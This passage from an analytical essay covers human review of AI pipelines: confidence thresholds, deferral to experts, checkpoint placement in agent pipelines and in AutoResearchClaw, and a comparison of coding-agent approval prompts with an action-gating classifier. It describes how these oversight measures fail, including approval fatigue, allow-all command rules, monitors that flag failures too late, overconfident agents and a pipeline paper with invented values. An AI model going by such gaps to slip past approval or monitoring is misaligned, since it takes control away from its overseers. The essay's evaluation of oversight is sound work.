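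By contrast, the predictor that used the model's internal state ranked answers best, but its scores were too low by 22 points on average. Alves and Vermeersch reduced this gap to less than one point with Platt scaling, which works much like the correction of human probabilities described earlier. Platt scaling keeps the answers in the same order, so it can fix poor calibration but not poor ranking.

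In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model was highly overconfident, but its probabilities still contained useful information because it tended to give higher ones to the conjectures it went on to settle.

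In the claims example, the value of the score depends on how many of the 500 wrong letters it places in the lowest fifth:

| Wrong letters in the lowest fifth | Wrong letters sent | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (no better than a random fifth) | 459 | $53,900 |
| 40% | 398 | $47,800 |
| 60% | 337 | $41,700 |
| 80% | 276 | $35,600 |
| 100% | 215 | $29,500 |

With a random score, reviewing a fifth of the letters costs more than reviewing none. Going from 40% to 80% saves $12,200 a month without changing the handlers' work, so improving the score may be a better investment than hiring more reviewers.

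### Setting the threshold

The threshold is the score below which an item goes to a person. If the scores are calibrated, the rule gives the threshold directly, so a break-even risk of 8.2% means a threshold of 91.8%. Otherwise, a team can try different thresholds on past items with known answers and keep the one with the lowest total cost. It then has to check that threshold on items it has not used, because a threshold can fit one sample by luck. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* also limits the share of items sent to review to what reviewers have time for. If no threshold meets all the requirements, the system isn't ready to run without review, and the team must not relax the threshold after seeing the test errors.

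Choosing a confidence threshold because it sounds safe can waste a lot of reviewers' work. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a system that classifies defects on industrial surfaces and sends every case below 90% confidence to a person. In its test, this was 237 of 270 cases, or 88%. The system made only two errors, both among the 14 cases below 60%, and classified all 223 cases between 60% and 90% correctly. Calibration would have shown that the scores were too low, although two errors are far too few to set a new threshold.

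Many teams instead set a target for average accuracy, which can hide risky items. With Alves and Vermeersch's best predictor, 38.2% of answers could skip review at a target of 97%, 62.1% at 95% and 85.5% at 90%. These figures imply that lowering the target from 97% to 95% lets another 24% of all answers skip review, and about 8% of those are wrong. Lowering it to 90% adds another 23%, of which about 23% are wrong. An insurer with a break-even of 8.2% should review nearly all of this last group, even though an overall accuracy of 90% might sound acceptable.

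In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) set thresholds by cost for content moderation, where a model decides whether a post or video breaks the rules. They trained a predictor on the model's token probabilities, its stated confidence and whether it had reported missing evidence or an unclear policy. These reports also help in choosing who should get the case. Senior reviewers can handle missing evidence, but an unclear policy needs someone who can change it.

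On a set of English texts classified by GPT-4o mini, the predictor sent 148 items to reviewers, while simpler scores sent at least 331. Bachar and colleagues put the cost of this selective review at $38, compared with $127 for trusting every answer. However, their formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice, because it leaves the error out of the cost of missed errors and then subtracts its cost again. Counting the benefit once gives about $123, so selective review saved only about $4 compared with no review.

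The predictor worked well. The published costs imply that it caught about 100 of the 150 errors, roughly as many as the best simple score did, with fewer than half as many reviews. The saving was small because a review cost 64% as much as an error. Even a reviewer who catches every error, as the formula assumes, would therefore break even only when 64% of the items they review are wrong. If reviewers caught only 60% of the errors they saw, no review would have been worthwhile.

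### When the AI is confidently wrong

Reviewers can't correct errors in items they never see. In the claims example, 100 of the 276 remaining errors are in letters with high scores, and these errors would still go out even if the handlers made no mistakes in their reviews.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six leading models on 41 questions about invented finance and insurance documents, three times each. When the models had to search a full folder, Claude Fable 5 had the lowest rate of wrong answers given without running out of search budget, at 5.7% of runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest, at 32.5%. These rates depend partly on how a program graded the answers. Sánchez warns that the models express the same confidence whether they are right or wrong.

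How a model reached its answer can be a better guide. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol used up its search budget on 20% of the questions and then had to answer with what it had found. It got 44% of these right, compared with 88% of the others. A person who reviewed only the answers given after the budget ran out would have seen just over half of the model's errors. This would have been less useful for Fable 5, which ran out of budget on 55% of the questions and still got 72% of those right.

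Agents can be very overconfident about long tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded only 22% of the time. Asking them to look for bugs, instead of simply judging the work, gave the best calibration. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through a task were 77% confident on average, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. By the end, their confidence had fallen to 65%. Early confidence predicted failure poorly, so a threshold applied then would miss many runs that later fail.

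Scores can also become less reliable when the inputs change. Alves and Vermeersch found that 95% of answers scoring above a fixed threshold of 0.5 were right on familiar data, but only 88% were right on unfamiliar data. A new invoice format could have a similar effect on a claims pipeline.

They therefore recommend that people also review some of the high-confidence answers. If the insurer reviews only low-scoring letters, it will never find the confident errors, and its score will seem better than it is. Reviewing a random sample of 200 of the 8,000 unread letters costs $800 a month. The sample should contain two or three wrong letters at an error rate of 1.25%, and about ten if the rate rises to 5%. This sample can reveal a large change but not a small one, and the insurer would need many more cases to decide to stop reviews altogether.

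### Models that learn when to defer

A confidence threshold is based on how likely the AI is to be wrong, not on whether a person would do better. Suppose an insurer's AI decides 70% of storm claims correctly and its handlers 60%, while for car repairs the AI gets 90% right and the handlers 99%. A threshold of 80% would send the storm claims to the handlers, who are worse at them, and leave the car repairs to the AI. The insurer would get more claims right by doing the opposite.

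"Learning to defer" trains a system to decide which cases to pass to a person, taking into account both the model's accuracy and the person's. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the approach to Madras and colleagues, who proposed it in 2018 to make the joint decisions of people and AI fairer and more accurate. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag developed a method for training the model and the deferral rule together, and proved that it approaches the best combination of the two given enough data. Later researchers improved the estimates of how likely the expert is to be right.

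In the standard version, the person decides deferred cases without the AI, and the AI decides all the others without the person. Handlers would then decide claims from scratch instead of checking drafts, which would make h much larger. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) proposes an alternative in which the person makes every decision and the system learns what information to show them. This may suit decisions that people are legally required to make, but it saves less work.

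The methods still depend on demanding assumptions. The method in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) needs training cases with recorded answers from the experts, and assumes that conditions stay the same after training. It doesn't cover experts whose behaviour changes or who are unavailable. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies overloaded experts, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) studies experts who change over time. Until such methods are easier to use, a company could get some of the benefit by comparing how well the AI and its handlers do on each type of claim and setting a separate threshold for each type.

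### Labelling parking spaces

*Parking Space Ground Truth Test Automation by Artificial Intelligence* (Rohe, Margreiter and Mörtl, 2025) measured how the quality of a pipeline's output rises as people review more of it. The pipeline helps test a service that finds free parking spaces with the ultrasonic sensors of passing cars. For the test, engineers need to know which of the gaps the sensors detect are real parking spaces. A neural network labels each gap from video, and a test engineer checks the low-confidence labels.

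The researchers used six test drives with 304 gaps. They measured quality as the average of two F1 scores, one for gaps that are parking spaces and one for gaps that are not. The F1 score for parking spaces combines the share of proposed spaces that are real with the share of real spaces found.

| Human time | Share of all labels checked by hand | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 79.2% |
| 7.7 minutes | about 33% | 90% |
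| 23.7 minutes | 100% | 100% |

Rohe and colleagues give the human time as 29.3% and 89.97%, which are percentages of the 26.3 minutes of driving, not of the full labelling effort. Labelling all 304 gaps at 4.67 seconds each takes 23.7 minutes, or 90% of the driving time, so the perfect score required a person to label every gap.

The engineer's first 7.7 minutes raised the score by 10.8 points, or 1.4 points per minute. The remaining 16 minutes raised it by 10 points, or 0.6 per minute. The gain per minute fell by more than half because the engineer had already dealt with the most doubtful labels.

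The last few percentage points gained by human labelling may not be real. The study treated human labels as the correct answers, so a fully hand-labelled set scored 100% by definition. In terms of the review rule, this assumes a catch rate of 100% and no new errors. But the researchers had found five mistakes in their own labels and estimated that people would actually score 96.9%. The tool reached 96.6% when it labelled 40% of the gaps alone. Having a person label those too would have raised the score by about as much as the likely human error.

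A better labelling tool saved far more time than automation did. Engineers used to need more than 20 hours to analyse a drive of almost 30 minutes. With a tool that jumps to each gap, labelling everything by hand takes about 27 minutes, though the comparison is rough because the drives used different camera set-ups. When reviews are cheaper, more cases are also worth reviewing. If the insurer's reviews cost $1 instead of $4, the risk at which a review breaks even would fall from 8.2% to 3.3%.

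### One radiologist or two

A randomised trial in Sweden used an AI risk score to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the country's breast-screening programme. The trial assigned about 106,000 women either to this procedure or to one supported by AI, in which software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

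Only 7.2% of the examinations in the AI group had a score of 10. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites earlier studies in which examinations with this score included 87% to 90% of the cancers detected at screening. If the lower figure also held in the trial, screening found cancer in about one in 13 women with a score of 10, compared with one in 1,100 of the others. Because of this difference, a second reading is much more valuable for women with a score of 10.

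Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, added data on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one.

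| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, without raising more false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% less common, but the difference could be due to chance, because the confidence interval runs from 35% less common to 18% more common. The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of more than 20%, which it did by a small margin.

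The share of cancers found at screening was higher mostly because screening found 76 additional cancers. There were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, and finding those would raise the share without helping the patient. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which is reassuring. But as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, none of the trial's analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis.

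The trial also can't separate the effect of the sorting from that of the AI's other help. Radiologists saw the risk scores, and the AI marked suspicious areas in the image when the score was 8 or more. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Korean study in which a single radiologist read each examination, and similar AI support raised detection by 13.8%. The support probably accounts for part of the Swedish gain too. The trial does establish that radiologists with this support could do without a second reader for about 93% of examinations and still find at least as many cancers.

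Removing the first reader too would be riskier. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* estimated the effect of having nobody read examinations with scores from 1 to 5. In its sample of past examinations, which contained an unusually large number of cancers, this would have cut reading by 54%. The unread examinations would have included 1.6% of the cancers that radiologists had found and 24.3% of the interval cancers. Radiologists had not caught the interval cancers either, but without a reader there would be no chance of catching them.

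Newer software has not solved this problem. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that an updated version of Transpara gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figure stayed at about 45%. Many of these may not have been visible at the previous screening, since Lång and colleagues cite studies in which only 20% to 30% had shown highly suspicious signs then. Even so, a score can look much better when researchers test it on cancers that radiologists found than on those they missed. An insurer that tests its confidence score only on errors its handlers caught could likewise overestimate how well the score works.

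## Choosing where in the pipeline a person should step in

In a pipeline with several stages, a person could check the work after any of them. If each of five stages is right 95% of the time and no stage corrects an earlier one, the whole run is right only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). With 20 stages, the figure falls to 36%.

### Early and late checks

Suppose 100 runs go through the five stages, and a person has time to check each run once. After the first stage, five runs are wrong. If the person catches 80% of them, or four runs, the AI has to redo only one stage in each. After the last stage, about 23 runs are wrong. If the person catches 60% of them, or about 14 runs, the AI has to redo about three stages in each, starting from the first wrong stage.

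A late check stops more errors, but an early one avoids more wasted work. If a stage takes seconds, redoing it hardly matters, so the late check is better. If each stage takes a day of experiments, the early check may be better. A late check can also reveal a problem after it has become impossible to fix. For example, a claims handler may find at the end that there are no photographs of a damaged roof, when the roofers have already repaired it.

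Errors may also become harder to spot as later stages build on them. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) tested a chain of four AI agents that took figures from company filings, calculated changes, wrote a report and reviewed it. They planted 346 wrong figures in the first agent's output. A language model without access to the filings flagged 72.0% of the errors in that output and 50.9% in the last agent's output. By then, a wrong cost figure could have led to a wrong growth rate and a sentence about supply problems.

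Singh and Pawar also tried an automated check that compared figures with reference values. When it ran after every handoff, 16.2% of the errors remained, compared with 58.4% when it ran only at the end and 60.7% with no check. This comparison overstates the effect of position, because the end check could only detect errors, whereas the earlier ones passed corrections to the next agent. A more useful comparison is between the first check, which caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three together, which caught 76.9%. Repeating the check therefore added almost nothing, but every error entered at the first stage, which gave the first check an advantage it would not have in most pipelines.

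Many errors start early. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,184 failed runs by coding agents, with a median length of 27 steps. In half of the runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7. Half were past recovery by about step 12, but the first visible sign of trouble typically came only around step 16. The decisive error was an unchecked assumption in 30.7% of the runs, and in 14.9% the agent ignored a stated requirement. An early reviewer should therefore check the agent's assumptions as well as its output.

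An alarm that calls a person when a run goes wrong often comes too late, though it would be more convenient than a fixed early checkpoint. Zhao and colleagues had another AI model monitor some of the runs, and it flagged fewer than 9% of failures before they became unrecoverable. Stopping for every error would waste a lot of a reviewer's time, because 71% of successful runs contained an error that the agent corrected itself. The 77% in the simple calculation is therefore too pessimistic for agents that can correct themselves.

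The evidence for early checks is mixed. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) traced most unrecoverable failures to a flawed plan in the first step. But *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025), which planted errors in a small model's solutions to school maths problems, found that a wrong number in the last of four steps reduced accuracy by 51.7%, compared with 14.6% for one in the second step. The model had no chance to correct itself after the last step.

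### What a person can still change

The best time to ask a person a question depends on what the question is about. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes more than 6,000 runs in which agents received missing information at different points. Information about the goal lost nearly all its value after the first 10% of the run, so agents should ask what the user wants at the start. Information about the inputs stayed useful until about halfway. After the midpoint, agents did worse with a clarification of any kind than with none.

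*Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) analyzes mathematically when a person should check the work. Under its assumptions, the gaps between checks should stay the same or grow as the work goes on.

People should also make some decisions before they can see the result. A researcher who knows that one statistical method gives the hoped-for answer may find reasons to prefer that method. In the social science pipeline described in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), people therefore make the decisions at each checkpoint before they can see the estimates that depend on those decisions.

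An early check can do harm if the work is already right. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an AI assistant for six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm or booking a flight. Some could edit the assistant's plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and the rest neither.

| People involved in | Tasks done correctly |
|---|---|
| Neither planning nor execution | 54% |
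| Planning only | 47% |
| Execution only | 53% |
| Both | 56% |

These differences were not statistically significant, but the averages combine tasks where involvement helped with tasks where it hurt. In a currency task, the assistant had wrongly combined two transactions in one step of its plan. Nobody succeeded without editing the plan, and 10% to 13% succeeded with editing. In the alarm task, the plan was already right, and success fell from 95% with no involvement to 75% when people could edit only the plan. In a task about a trip to Japan, the plan was right but the assistant often picked the wrong itinerary while carrying it out, and involving people only in execution raised success from 6% to 23%. The assistant used GPT-3.5, which is very old, so today's success rates would be different. The experiment is still a reason not to have people edit plans that rarely need it.

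A reviewer who finds an error must also be able to send the work back far enough to fix its cause. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. It judged that going back to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them, but that in 56 the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or a rule about when to stop, so the agents would have repeated it. A "reject" button that only reruns the last stage would be of little use in those cases. The model also found that 68 of the runs contained evidence against the error before they failed, and that agents acted on it in only seven. A checkpoint might help more if it showed the reviewer such evidence alongside the latest output. These are an AI's judgments about old runs, and nobody has tested the remedies by running the agents again.

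### Seven levels of involvement in AutoResearchClaw

The most direct comparison of checkpoint positions comes from AutoResearchClaw, the 23-stage pipeline that turns a research idea into a paper. Liu and colleagues ran it on ten topics at each of seven levels of human involvement. They scored the papers from 1 to 10 and counted scores of 5 or higher as acceptances.

| Where people step in | Valid runs | Mean quality of valid runs | Accepted, as a share of valid runs | Accepted, per 10 topics started |
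|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 8 | 4.03 | 25.0% | 2 |
| Three checkpoints: literature screening, experiment design, final quality check | 10 | 5.03 | 50.0% | 5 |
| Early only: literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3 |
| Late only: analysis of results, draft, final quality check | 6 | 5.08 | 50.0% | 3 |
| Targeted: all six of the early and late stages | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 7 |
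| The end of each of eight phases | 7 | 4.86 | 42.9% | 3 |
| Every stage | 10 | 5.19 | 50.0% | 5 |

Liu and colleagues report acceptances as a share of valid runs, which makes a level look better than it is when many of its runs fail. The last column counts all ten topics. Targeted input still comes first, with seven accepted papers against five for approval at every stage. Its lead in quality shrinks much more than its lead in acceptances, to an average of 5.8 against 5.2 if invalid runs count as zero.

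Three checkpoints produced five accepted papers, as many as approval at all 23 stages. They did better than the early-only and late-only levels, which also had three checkpoints each, but all in one half of the pipeline.

Early input mainly made the experiments feasible. On one topic, it cut an experiment from 240 combinations of conditions to 60, few enough for the system to run. But the claims written in later stages could still go beyond the results. Late input kept the claims in line with the results, but it could not supply results the experiments had not produced. Of the 13 invalid runs across all levels, 11 stopped at the drafting stage, where the software does not write a paper without usable measurements.

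Liu and colleagues say only six late-only runs were valid because of this missing evidence. That can't be the whole explanation, because eight runs with no human input were valid, and the two levels are identical until the analysis of results. The difference of two runs may be luck, and it is as large as the difference in accepted papers between targeted input and approval at every stage.

### A paper full of zeros

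One of the ten topics, T10, compared methods for cross-validation, which estimates how well a model will work by repeatedly testing it on data held back from training. Without human input, the pipeline tested eight methods and reported exactly zero bias for all of them. An automated checker warned that the results were identical, but the run continued and produced a complete paper. The paper also passed the check for invented numbers, because the zeros were real measurements. It did not show which method was best, and it scored 4.0.

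In the targeted run, the guidance was to make sure that the methods gave different results, that the slowest method fit within the time limit, and that the paper made no claims beyond what the logs supported. The experiment then found differences between nine methods, and the paper scored 8.0. Someone who saw only the finished paper from the first run could have rejected it, but would have had to send it back to the experiment stage to get anything useful.

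The guidance addressed the specific problem that had spoiled the automatic run. A researcher with a new topic might not think to ask about that problem, so this case is better evidence of what good advice can achieve than of what a typical reviewer would contribute.

### Scripted reviewers and automated scores

Ten topics are too few to rank seven levels. If two levels were equally good and all runs were independent, a gap at least as wide as seven acceptances to two would occur about 7% of the time, and one at least as wide as seven to five about 65% of the time. The experiment therefore gives moderate evidence that targeted input is better than none, but hardly any that it is better than approval at every stage.

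The number of interventions is also unclear. The table in the paper gives six for targeted input and 23 for approval at every stage, while the text gives 19 and 29. The appendix adds an unspecified number of "smart pauses" to the six targeted stages, which might explain the 19. If 19 is right, targeted input required nearly as many interventions as the pipeline has stages, so it is not a low-effort alternative.

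Liu and colleagues scripted the human interventions, as they state in the appendix, so the experiment can't show how much effort real people would need or how many errors they would miss. Approval fatigue also couldn't affect the scripted approvals. Liu and colleagues suggest that approvals at unimportant stages "add noise without information", but it is hard to see why a scripted "approve" would make a paper worse. The lower score for approval at every stage could also be due to chance or to extra guidance during the smart pauses.

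The quality scores appear to come from the pipeline itself. The appendix calls the 4.0 and 8.0 for T10 "Stage-20" scores, and stage 20 is the pipeline's own quality check. Some of the scripted guidance targeted this same stage. A good score also doesn't guarantee a sound paper. When Liu and colleagues switched off the check for invented numbers in another experiment, three of the five accepted papers contained values that nobody had measured.

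Liu and colleagues used a stricter method to grade only the experiments and their analysis on 25 topics. Two AI reviewers scored each run, and human experts scored a subset. The pipeline scored 0.648 out of 1 with targeted human input and 0.596 without any. This suggests that people improve the research much less than the jump from two accepted papers to seven implies, although these scores don't cover the writing.

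### Pausing when the system is uncertain

AutoResearchClaw's SmartPause feature pauses a run when the system is uncertain. Whether it pauses also depends on the output's quality and the stage's importance, according to the *Human-in-the-Loop Co-Pilot Guide*. Stages that the user always approves go through automatically in later runs.

This saves effort if those stages are reliable. But if a researcher approves their output without reading it, the system will stop pausing at them even if those stages are unreliable. An occasional random pause would help reveal this. SmartPause also depends on the system predicting when it is likely to be wrong, which is as difficult for a stage as for a single case. Liu and colleagues did not test SmartPause separately from the targeted checkpoints. In the T10 run, the simpler rule of pausing whenever an automated checker raised a warning would have worked.

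The guide estimates 30 to 60 minutes of human time per run, compared with two to four hours of automatic work, but gives no measurements to support this. The delay can be much longer, because the pipeline waits up to 24 hours for an answer by default. In the guide's example, it pauses at 18:42 and the researcher replies the next morning, so waiting for one answer takes longer than all the automatic and human work combined.

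### More computing instead of more effort

A team could also let the pipeline try several times and keep the best result. Liu and colleagues tested this without people in a separate experiment, running the pipeline three times on each of the same ten topics. It completed a paper on every topic, with a mean quality of 5.62, but only three were accepted.

A run costs $3 to $15 in language-model use, so two extra attempts cost $6 to $30. If a researcher's time costs $60 an hour, the 30 to 60 minutes given in the guide cost $30 to $60. At face value, targeted input costs more but produces seven accepted papers instead of three.

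The protocols are too different for this comparison to settle the matter. The unassisted pipeline had three attempts per topic, while each level of human involvement had one. Keeping the highest of three scores raises the average even if the individual attempts are no better. The human-assisted runs might also have scored higher with three attempts. A fair test would give both approaches the same budget, including the cost of human time, and have independent reviewers score the papers without knowing which approach produced them.

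The three acceptances suggest that repeating runs has limited benefit. Two of ten papers were accepted in the single runs without people. If every attempt had an independent 20% chance, about half of the topics should have had an acceptable paper after three attempts. Getting only three could be chance, but some topics may also fail for the same reason every time, and more computing won't help with those.

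### Checkpoints in health technology assessment

Health technology assessment examines whether a treatment works well enough to justify its cost. In *WHERE MUST THE HUMAN REMAIN IN THE LOOP?*, Dhaundiyal, Prasad and colleagues compared where to place human checkpoints in an AI pipeline that gathers evidence for such assessments. They presented the study in November 2026 at a conference of ISPOR, a society for health economics and outcomes research. The study covered ten cancer-treatment scenarios and 100 intermediate outputs, such as extracted evidence and citations. Experts judged 40 of the outputs to be wrong, 14 of them seriously.

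| Review | Errors that survived | Serious errors that survived |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 14 |
| Final output only | 24 | 1 |
| Midpoint only | 14 | 0 |
| Each decision-critical stage | 0 | 0 |

Midpoint review took place after the pipeline had extracted the evidence and chosen which treatments and outcomes to compare. It removed more errors than final review, apparently with the same number of pauses for human input. Final review still removed 13 of the 14 serious errors, which may be enough if the less serious ones do little harm.

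Dhaundiyal and colleagues decided in advance which checkpoint could reasonably catch each type of error, then counted the errors that would remain. Reviewers did not catch these errors during the study, so the zero for stage-by-stage review follows from assuming that every error would be caught at one checkpoint or another. If experts caught only 60% of the errors assigned to them, about 16 errors would remain after stage-by-stage review, 24 after midpoint review and 30 after final review. The order would stay the same as long as the experts were equally good at every checkpoint.

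The abstract says that stage-by-stage review required more contacts with experts but doesn't say how many. If each of the five kinds of output had its own review, the ten scenarios would need 50 reviews instead of ten. Without the actual number, the study can't show whether the extra effort is worthwhile, and its authors call for a test that measures time and effort in real use. They all work for Evalueserve, a company that sells research services.

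### A procedure for placing checkpoints

A team can choose positions for its checkpoints in five steps:

1. List the stages and what each one passes to the next. The boundaries between stages are natural places to stop. In the pipeline in *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (2026), an engineer can approve the work, request changes or end the session at every boundary.
2. Estimate how often each stage goes wrong, and what an error there costs to undo if someone finds it immediately, at the end, or after the output has left the pipeline.
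3. Write down what a person at each point could see and change. A reviewer who has only a polished summary may be unable to find an error in the data behind it.
4. Mark the decisions that nobody can reverse, such as a payment, a deletion or a publication. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes approval before an action, review after it, and stopping only when there is a sign of risk. Irreversible decisions with serious consequences need the first of these, while review afterwards may be enough for work that is easy to undo.
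5. Spend the remaining reviewing time where it saves the most.

For the last step, a rough estimate of the saving is:

saving = errors present × catch rate × (cost if found later − cost if found now) − cost of all reviews

Suppose 20 of 100 experiment designs are flawed, and a researcher catches 75% of the flaws by spending $10 worth of time on each design. If running a flawed experiment wastes $100, the checkpoint saves 15 × $100 − $1,000 = $500. If it wastes only $20, the checkpoint loses $700. Any errors the researcher introduces would make both results worse.

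For the insurer's claims pipeline, the first four steps might produce this table:

| Stage | Undoing an error | What a handler can see | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the claim | Correct a figure and rerun in seconds | The invoice next to the extracted amount | Yes |
| Classify the claim | Change the category and rerun in seconds | The policy, photographs and invoice | Yes |
| Draft the decision | Edit the letter | The letter, the amount and all the evidence | Yes |
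| Send the letter and payment | Recover money or apologise to the customer | The same, but too late | Often not |

An early checkpoint would save little time because the first three stages take only seconds to rerun. One checkpoint just before the letter and payment go out is usually enough, as long as the handler can see the invoice and the policy next to the letter and can send the claim back to any earlier stage. Missing photographs are an exception because getting them may take days and may become impossible once repairs begin. The pipeline should send the customer a request for them as soon as the claim arrives, which doesn't require a handler.

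A research pipeline needs a different arrangement because its experiments are slow and expensive. A person should review the design before the experiments run and the results before the AI writes them up. In either case, reviewers should record both the stage where each error began and the stage where they found it. If most of the errors found in the final check began at one early stage, the team can try moving the checkpoint there and see whether the total cost falls.

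## Replacing human approval with automated checks

A handler who checks every payment adds effort and delay to every claim, even at a well-chosen checkpoint. An automated check could do the job in seconds. Before switching, the insurer would need to know how many errors the handler and the automated check each catch, and how many both catch. The best evidence comes from coding agents, which ask for permission so often that the companies behind them now hand many of these decisions to a second AI model.

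### How programmers answer approval prompts

In its manual mode, Claude Code stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole piece of work.

The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users may also reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so the two figures don't measure the same kind of scrutiny.

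Many users have got rid of the prompts, which is more worrying. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking. Some of these rules allow every command. Others allow any Python script, which is nearly as broad because a script can also delete files. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of people using Codex, the company's coding agent, allowed every command that starts with "python". A company whose programmers have such rules may wrongly believe that a person approves each command.

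### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

As users gain experience, they let an agent run without approvals more often, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

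Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step (acting as a "gate," in Baum and Laux's terms) and instead watch for trouble (acting as a "switch").

The figures fit this explanation but don't establish it. Someone who approves every action can redirect Claude by refusing one, so they have less reason to interrupt. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who dislike the tool probably leave before their 750th session, so the experienced group may also contain a different kind of user. The figures also don't measure whether people interrupted early enough to prevent damage.

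Claude also stops by itself to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It most commonly stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of these stops). An automated check can't make that choice, because it depends on what the user wants. A team that removes approval prompts may therefore still want to keep these questions.

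### A dangerous command in front of 1,053 testers

In auto mode, Claude Code replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a second model that decides whether an action may run. To compare this classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Anthropic also ran the classifier on the same commands.

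People stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier stopped 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that 800 were stopped only by the classifier and six only by a person, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table:

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person let it through | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

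The classifier and the person together would have stopped 943 commands, so adding the person raises the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The classifier missed 116 commands. If these had been no harder for people to catch than the rest, people would have stopped about 16 of them. They stopped six, so people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands.

If each session has 50 prompts and each takes ten seconds to answer, the testers spend 146 hours in total answering them. People stop about one dangerous command per hour of this work without a classifier, but once a classifier is in place, they stop only one more per 24 hours than it would stop alone.

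People also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, as approval fatigue would predict. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Some of this decline may come from differences between people, since those who click quickly reach more prompts. But even 17% is so far below the classifier's 89% that more breaks would not have closed the gap.

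People probably review commands more carefully at work than they did in the test. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and a programmer connected to a live customer database would have more reason to read the command. If a careful reviewer caught half of the classifier's 116 misses, the combined catch rate would be 94.5%. The result is good evidence against relying on people who click through prompts, but it provides little evidence about careful review. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers can leave it running. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts but notes that it still let 11% of the commands through.

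Anthropic's figures from real use are weaker evidence because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode. Among its business customers, users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. But programmers who produce a lot of code have the most reason to avoid approval prompts, so they may have submitted more even without auto mode.

Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages depend on how readily the systems flag each kind of session. For example, 63 harmful sessions would be 6.3% of 1,000 flagged manual sessions but 2.4% of 2,625 flagged auto-mode sessions.

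### A fast filter and a slower check

The classifier's 89% catch rate means little without its false-alarm rate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives false-alarm rates for an earlier version and explains how the system limits false alarms and computation.

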